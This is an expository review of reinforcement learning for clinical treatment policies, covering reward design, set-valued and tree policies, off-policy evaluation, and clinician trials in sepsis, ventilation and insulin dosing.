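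The test's outcome also depends on how much doctors agree. If nearly all of them follow one guideline, there is little evidence about the alternatives, so the program usually stays with the guideline. If doctors use several treatments, there is more evidence about each, and a better one is more likely to pass.

Sonabend-W and colleagues tried the method on 12,991 sepsis records and found that it hardly departed from what clinicians did. Several methods without such a test had much lower estimated values. The team concluded that the data did not support improving on the clinicians' policy. This result is much more modest and more believable than Wu's estimate from the same database.

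However, the test compares treatments only by the reward, which in this study was based on SOFA and did not include side effects. A gentler treatment with the same effect on SOFA would therefore fail the test. Sonabend-W and colleagues suggest showing physicians when treatments have similar estimated values, so they can choose the one with less risk of side effects. The choice of $\alpha$ is also a judgement about how much evidence should be enough to change a patient's treatment.

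### When reviewers disagree

Revising a reward is harder when clinicians want different changes. Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* that doctors' use of fluids and vasopressors varies widely. Ji and colleagues examined 100 states and found that the most common treatment in each accounted for only 35.7% of decisions on average. But each state is a cluster of similar patients, so some of this variation may reflect differences between patients that the clustering missed.

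Studies that give clinicians the same case are more informative. The physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study were split on about half of the dilemmas, though the researchers had written them to be difficult. Clinicians agreed more closely when Tan and colleagues asked them to score how well a patient's stay had gone, although the researchers supplied the scale. This suggests that clinicians may find it easier to agree on whether an outcome was good than on which treatment to give.

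Disagreement among reviewers can also make the revision loop unstable. Plan A and the gentler plan B from earlier score equally when the weight on burden is 0.12. Suppose one reviewer finds the policy too aggressive and raises the weight to 0.20, which selects plan B. The next finds it too cautious and lowers the weight to 0.05, which selects plan A. If each reviewer can overwrite the previous reviewer's weight, the final policy depends on who reviewed it last.

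How the team should handle a doctor's correction depends on what the correction is about. If one doctor points out that vasopressors raise blood pressure within half an hour, the team should check the evidence and correct the model rather than take a vote, even if nobody else noticed. If doctors disagree about the best dose and the evidence is weak, the team can keep both versions and see which recommendations change. But if they disagree about how much burden is worth accepting for a better chance of survival, the team shouldn't automatically apply either doctor's weighting to the patient.

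None of the studies in this section had patients review the recommendations. Ji's study comes closest, but the second patient's wishes appear only because his medical notes mention them. Wu and colleagues say that future systems should consider patients' needs, including side effects, cost and time in intensive care, but their reward omits them. Sedated patients cannot take part during treatment, but survivors and bereaved relatives could review the same pairs of real and simulated courses. They may notice things that clinicians accept as routine, such as another day in intensive care for a very small expected benefit.

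### What a published reward should record

The position paper *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in this kind of clinical work. It offers practical guidelines and calls for reward designs to be "benchmarked, published, and rewarded" as research in their own right. *medR*, published the following year, still says that clinical reward design is little studied and has no guidelines.

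A published formula is a start, but it would not have revealed the faults in the sepsis model. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes documents called Reward Reports, and warns that changing the information a program receives can change what its reward means. The artificial endings in the AI Clinician did exactly that. A useful record for a clinical system would include at least the following:

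| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full formula, discount factor, step length and treatment of incomplete stays | The same ±100 reward can favour early discharge if incomplete stays get artificial endings |
| Who chose each number and why, including whether patients had a say | Readers can tell medical evidence from a value judgement |
| Every version tried, and the fault that led to each change | A new penalty may be hiding a problem in the data |
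| The number of patients behind each unusual recommendation | Six survivors can make a rare treatment look best |
| The cases reviewed, and any disagreements between reviewers | A single final weight can conceal a split |
| When to review the targets | The accepted haemoglobin range may change |

Benchmarking rewards is harder, because comparing two rewards requires a separate standard of good care, which someone also has to choose. Benchmarking the review process would avoid part of this problem. Researchers could put known faults into a simulated system, such as artificial endings or a treatment that only six patients received, and measure how often clinicians and engineers find each fault and identify its cause.

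## Why a guarantee of optimality may count for less than a policy people can read

An optimal policy is optimal only for the model and reward used to define it, though clinicians may take "optimal" to mean the best treatment available. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, set out the standard result, which Richard Bellman published in 1957. In any Markov decision process (a model with states, treatments, transition probabilities and a reward), some policy that assigns one treatment to each state has an expected total reward at least as high as every other policy's. This is true even if the model's probabilities are wrong and its reward doesn't reflect what anyone wants.

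Q-learning, which learns from data, is guaranteed to find the best policy only if, among other conditions, it updates the Q-value of every treatment in every state infinitely often. Hospital records are finite, so designers go through them repeatedly. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) trained a sepsis policy on about 14,700 patients by sampling a million courses of treatment from their records, so each patient came up nearly 70 times on average. Repetition brings the Q-values closer to those of the best policy for these records, but it adds no information about other patients.

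### Where hospital records fall short

A study of septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, shows how far real records can be from the theorem's conditions. Doctors usually start with noradrenaline and may add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to develop and test a policy for when to add vasopressin. According to Lesnick's summary on the website JournalFeed, the policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% interval 9% to 27%).

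Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS to teach clinicians how to read such studies. They point out that the data left out antibiotics, bacterial cultures and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. A team that gives antibiotics promptly may also start vasopressin promptly, and vasopressin would then get credit for the antibiotics' effect. The *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result, is a risk ratio of 1.46 with both the treatment and the outcome. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to make the interval include no benefit.

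The policy also differs greatly from practice. At least 56% of patients never received a drug that it would have given them, so their outcomes under the policy have to be estimated from similar patients who did. The policy compares patients by 14 current measurements, so it must treat two patients who match on all 14 alike, even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. Murray and colleagues call this *state aliasing* and suggest adding recent trends and earlier treatments to the state.

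The reward is also open to dispute. It subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 point each time the noradrenaline dose falls, so 20 reductions offset a death. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors give less noradrenaline. Randomised trials confirm that vasopressin-type drugs reduce the need for noradrenaline and similar drugs, but the evidence that they improve survival is weak (pooled relative risk of death 0.95, 0.87 to 1.04). The reward therefore favours vasopressin even if the drug prevents no deaths. Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a penalty for death so large that the smaller rewards cannot outweigh it.

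### Why each policy wins under its own reward

OVISS at least compared deaths. Many studies compare total rewards, and the theorem means that such a comparison shows very little. If a program has solved its model exactly, no clinician can outscore the resulting policy in that model. This holds for any reward, even one that gives a point for every dose with an even number of millilitres.

Two learned policies are also hard to compare, because each reward favours the policy trained on it. Scoring each policy by its own reward does not help. With Ana's weight of 0.05 on burden, her policy chooses plan A and scores 0.765. With Ben's weight of 0.3, his policy chooses plan B and scores 0.680. Ana's higher score does not show that her policy is better, because doubling Ben's reward would raise his score to 1.360 without changing the treatment his policy chooses.

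Researchers can avoid this by reporting survival and burden separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. Tan and colleagues avoided it by relating patients' outcomes to their doctors' departures from each policy, but this method measures an association, whereas off-policy evaluation is at least meant to estimate a causal effect.

### Returning every treatment that is nearly as good

If the estimates are rough and the reward leaves things out, a small difference in Q-value is a poor reason to hide a treatment from a doctor. In 2011 Milani Fard and Pineau proposed policies that return a list. Tang and colleagues call them *set-valued policies* and developed a way to learn them from data. The list for state $s$ is

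$$\Pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\Pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)\}$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best value anyone could achieve from that state, and $\zeta$ is the fraction of it that the designer is willing to give up. For a single decision between plans A, B and C, the lists are as follows:

| Reward | List at $\zeta$ = 0.02 | List at $\zeta$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival minus 0.05 × burden (Ana) | A | A, B, C |
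| Survival minus 0.3 × burden (Ben) | B | B |
| Survival only, 1 for survival and 0 for death | A | A, C |
| Survival only, +100 for survival and −100 for death | A | A |

With Ana's weight, the three plans score 0.765, 0.730 and 0.735. At $\zeta$ = 0.05 the cut-off is 0.727, so all three stay, including plan C, which does not rank first under any weighted sum. At $\zeta$ = 0.02 the cut-off is 0.750 and only plan A remains.

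The two survival-only rewards express the same goal but give different lists, because a percentage of a score depends on where the scale puts zero. On the ±100 scale, 80% survival scores 60 points, so a $\zeta$ of 5% allows a loss of 3 points, or one and a half percentage points of survival. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same $\zeta$ allows a loss of four percentage points. A hospital should therefore state the margin in lives, whatever scale the program uses.

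Ben's preferred plan is on neither survival-only list at $\zeta$ = 0.05. On the 0-to-1 scale, it would need a margin of 7.5% to be included. Templin and colleagues point out that a set-valued policy lets people choose only among options that are already close in value under the reward. It helps patients whose priorities differ slightly from the designer's, but not those who would give up several points of survival for a gentler treatment.

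When treatment involves a series of decisions, the designer also has to allow for what people will choose later. A simple rule would list every treatment whose value is within 5% of the best, assuming perfect choices afterwards. Somebody who picked the worst listed treatment at each of 18 steps could then end up with only 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of the best value. In the formula above, $Q^{\Pi}$ is the value if people pick the worst treatment on every later list, so the total loss stays within 5%.

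Tang and colleagues prove that such a policy exists if rewards are never negative and patients never return to an earlier state. Their sepsis task breaks both conditions, because death earns −100 and patients can move back and forth between the 750 clusters. In states with a negative value, the rule would exclude even the best treatment, so during learning the program uses the value of the single best treatment instead. Adding the time step to the state would stop patients from returning to an earlier one, but it would leave fewer patients in each state.

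### What the added choice cost

Milani Fard and Pineau applied their method to a randomised trial of treatments for depression with more than 4,000 patients and up to four treatment steps. The reward was 1 for remission and 0 otherwise. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second step, the strict optimum was cognitive therapy. A margin of 1.5% added the antidepressant sertraline, and a margin of 2% added two more drug options, so a patient could choose between talking therapy and tablets with a very small estimated loss. If the chance of remission were 50%, a 2% margin would be one percentage point. That is far less than a trial of this size could reliably detect across 19 treatments, so nobody could say with confidence that the "optimal" treatment was better than the others on the list.

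They also tested lists on people, although not on doctors. Players recruited online had ten clicks to find as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as they could. Some saw hints from a set-valued policy with a 10% margin.

| Target word | Computer alone | Player alone | Player with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
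| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 |

For the first three words, players with hints found significantly more pages than either players without them or the computer. For "animal", where the computer's model was poor, the hints made no clear difference. People can evidently improve on a reasonable list. But doctors rarely learn whether a dose was right as quickly as players see whether a page contains the word.

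In sepsis, Tang and colleagues set $\zeta$ at 0.05, and half of the patient states then had more than one recommended treatment. With a reward of ±100 for survival or death in hospital, one estimator gave a value of 91.6 for the single best policy and 84.3 for the lists of recommended treatments. A second estimator gave 92.2 and 89.7. Using the lists therefore lowered the estimated value by 8.0% or 2.7%, roughly 3.7 or 1.3 percentage points of survival. The two estimates for the lists differ by 5.4 on the reward scale, so the loss is about as large as the uncertainty in measuring it. Both figures also assume that somebody picks from the list almost at random, and a doctor who knows something the record omits could do better.

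Healthier patients had longer lists, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since 5% of a high value is a wider margin than 5% of a low one. Tang and colleagues chose a percentage because a fixed margin that is harmless for a stable patient could be devastating for a very sick one.

The policy often listed very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to giving neither, a result that needs caution. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that outcomes were similar either way. If so, the list gives a family an important choice between a heavy burden of treatment and none. But a treatment needed only five recorded uses in a state to be considered, and two poor estimates can be close by chance. The list should show how many patients received each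 option, or a doctor may mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that the treatments are equivalent.

### A ventilation policy in the form of a tree

A list still comes from Q-values that nobody can inspect by eye. Another approach limits the policy to a form that fits on a page. In *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025) trained decision trees, which APP-RL also uses, on 10,739 periods of ventilation in MIMIC-III. The program adds a split wherever doing so raises the Q-values, and each final branch prescribes a breath size, a pressure and an oxygen concentration.

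The reward adds the change in oxygen saturation when the patient is below 95% both before and after the step. It subtracts 0.375 for very large breaths and 0.75 for air with at least 60% oxygen. An improvement from 90% to 94% therefore adds 4 points, but an improvement from 90% to 96% adds none, and a fall from 96% to 88% subtracts none. Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding excess oxygen, but the rule also excludes some of the changes that matter most.

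They simulated each test patient's course under several policies. The fourth column below shows the published percentages multiplied by the number of patients in the test set, about 2,150.

| Policy | Ended at 95% saturation or above | Average change among the rest | Patients among the rest | Time on high oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of clinicians | 98.1% | −0.47 points | about 41 | 26% |
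| Deep neural network | 99.9% | +0.63 points | about 3 | 12% |
| Tree with up to three levels | 99.0% | −1.19 points | about 21 | 0% |
| Tree with up to five levels | 99.7% | −1.87 points | about 6 | 0% |

The abstract describes the trees as comparable to deep learning, but the discussion acknowledges that they perform worse in the sickest patients. The third column seems to support the discussion, but the comparison rests on about 3 simulated patients for the network and 6 or 21 for the trees. It also selects patients by outcome, so a policy that rescues more people changes which patients are compared. The simulator's average error was 1.56 points of saturation per step, about the size of the differences. These results cannot show how much performance is lost by using trees.

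The trees' own faults are easy to find. No branch of either tree in the table leads to 60% oxygen or more, although Lee and colleagues write that patients with severe respiratory failure may need it. A published branch of a four-level tree divides patients at blood carbon dioxide levels of 19.5 and 92.1 mmHg. The normal range is about 35 to 45, so nearly all patients fall into one group, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians use very different ranges. An intensive care doctor could raise both objections after reading the trees for a minute, whereas finding similar faults in a neural network requires testing it on many cases. However, reading the tree would not reveal the odd treatment of saturation, because that is in the reward formula.

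### How clinicians use a recommendation

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive care clinicians four real sepsis cases and recommendations from a rebuilt AI Clinician, which was optimized only for survival. They chose cases where the system disagreed with common practice. Each participant decided the first case without help. The second case came with a written recommendation, the third added a chart of the measurements that determined the patient's state, and the fourth showed five possible treatments with their scores and how often clinicians had used them.

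Clinicians made the same choice as the system about 42% of the time when they saw a recommendation, whichever display they used, and 33% of the time when they didn't. That is ten decisions out of 24 instead of eight. On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the system's usefulness 0.83 points higher and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher with the chart of measurements than with the written recommendation, but they didn't agree with the system more often. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the improvement in ratings.

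That chart showed why the program had put the patient in a certain cluster, but it gave no evidence that the recommended treatment worked. Clinicians who became more confident after seeing it may have mistaken an accurate description of the patient for a reason to follow the recommendation. One clinician noticed the gap, asked why low blood urea nitrogen should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the recommendation.

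Twelve of the 24 clinicians "negotiated", in the researchers' word. They accepted the fluids but not the vasopressor, changed the dose, or agreed with the plan but wanted to wait a couple of hours. Seven ignored the system, three either followed it completely or not at all, and two accepted some part of every recommendation. Negotiation may be good medicine, but no guarantee of optimality covers the resulting decision. A Q-value applies only if the doctor gives the whole treatment and then follows the program's later choices. Even a set-valued policy covers only the treatments on its list. If the list offers fluids alone or a vasopressor alone, a doctor who combines them has chosen a treatment the program may have excluded.

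The clinicians also found faults that a value estimate would not reveal. One compared a recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours to sprinkling water on the patient. Eleven said they would want more bedside information, such as how blood flow responded when they raised the patient's legs. The record contained no such test, so the state lacked information that these doctors knew how to get.

### Trials with patients

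An insulin system has come closer to clinical use. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on data from 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. The reward is a score from −1 to 1 for each glucose reading. The printed formula appears to have a misplaced bracket, because it would give every reading −1 if it uses natural logarithms. With the bracket where the constants suggest, the score peaks near 6.2 mmol/L, falls to zero at 10 and reaches −1 at about 12. Any reading under 3.9 also scores −1. A glucose level of 13 therefore scores the same as a level of 2, which can cause a coma within hours. A second training term pulls the doses towards those that clinicians gave, which may prevent some of the harm this scoring could do.

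Sixteen patients then received doses from the system for up to five days. Their doctors could reject any recommendation but accepted 90.2% of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose. The trial had no control group. When the researchers planned its size, they appear to have assumed that ordinary treatment by clinicians would lower glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the same fall they observed with the system. The trial shows that the system can work safely under supervision in a small group, but not that it does better than doctors.

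Wang and colleagues also had a readable alternative. One standard rule for long-acting insulin subtracts 2 units if fasting glucose is below 80 mg/dL, makes no change from 80 to 109, and adds 2 units from 110 to 139, 4 from 140 to 179 and 6 above that. The learned system came closer than the standard rules to the doses physicians had prescribed, but this doesn't show whether patients would do better with the system than with a table a nurse can memorise.

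Vasopressin timing raises the same question. OVISS used past records, and HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the model in clinical settings. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the model with simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when the noradrenaline dose exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start vasopressin too late for a fair test, and suggest a threshold of 0.25. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy started vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.20, while doctors started it at 0.37.

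A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is testing two such rules. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* compares starting vasopressin at a threshold of 0.1 with starting at 0.4, apparently in µg/kg/min, although the abstract gives milligrams. Hospitals switch between the two strategies, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial does not test the OVISS policy, but it could show whether starting earlier saves lives. A learned policy would then have to improve on the better threshold to justify its complexity.

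### When the higher-scoring policy should win

The strongest objection to readable policies is that patients need effective treatment more than their doctors need a policy they can read. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it worked. If a fair trial showed that an opaque system saved more lives than the best simple rule, with no greater burden, refusing to use it because nobody could read it would lead to avoidable deaths.

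Supporters of readable policies may argue that doctors will follow them more often. Suppose an opaque policy would add three percentage points of survival if doctors always followed it, and a readable decision tree would add two. If doctors follow the opaque policy 40% of the time and the tree 80%, and the benefit is proportional to how often they follow it, the tree adds 1.6 points and the opaque policy 1.2. But the assumption that doctors follow readable policies more often needs testing. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, explanations made clinicians like the system more but did not make them follow it more.

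Designing a policy that clinicians agree with can also preserve bad habits. Eight of the clinicians in that study expected the system to repeat the guidelines, and one said that doctors never go straight to vasopressors, although some evidence favours giving them early. Ventilation is a clearer example. Doctors used to give patients with acute lung injury large breaths, until a trial published in 2000 found that smaller ones cut deaths from about 40% to 31%, so a policy designed to satisfy doctors in 1999 would have kept the large breaths.

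The researchers in that trial tested a rule anyone could read, 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight, against 12 mL. A readable policy can differ from current practice, so hospitals can ask for a rule that doctors understand without letting them veto every change. A neural network trained to copy clinicians would still be unreadable, even if it matched current practice.

How much the score should count depends mostly on how the designers obtained it. For glucose, most people agree on the target range, readings arrive within hours, and a doctor can correct a poor dose the same day. A randomised trial could settle whether an opaque system beats the dosing table, and the trial's result should count for more than the table's simplicity. For sepsis and ventilation, most of the scores described here come from past records, and the two estimates for Tang's lists differed by more than five points.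 When the evidence is that uncertain or people disagree about the weights, a hospital has good reason to give up a few points of estimated value for a policy that doctors can check and patients can question.
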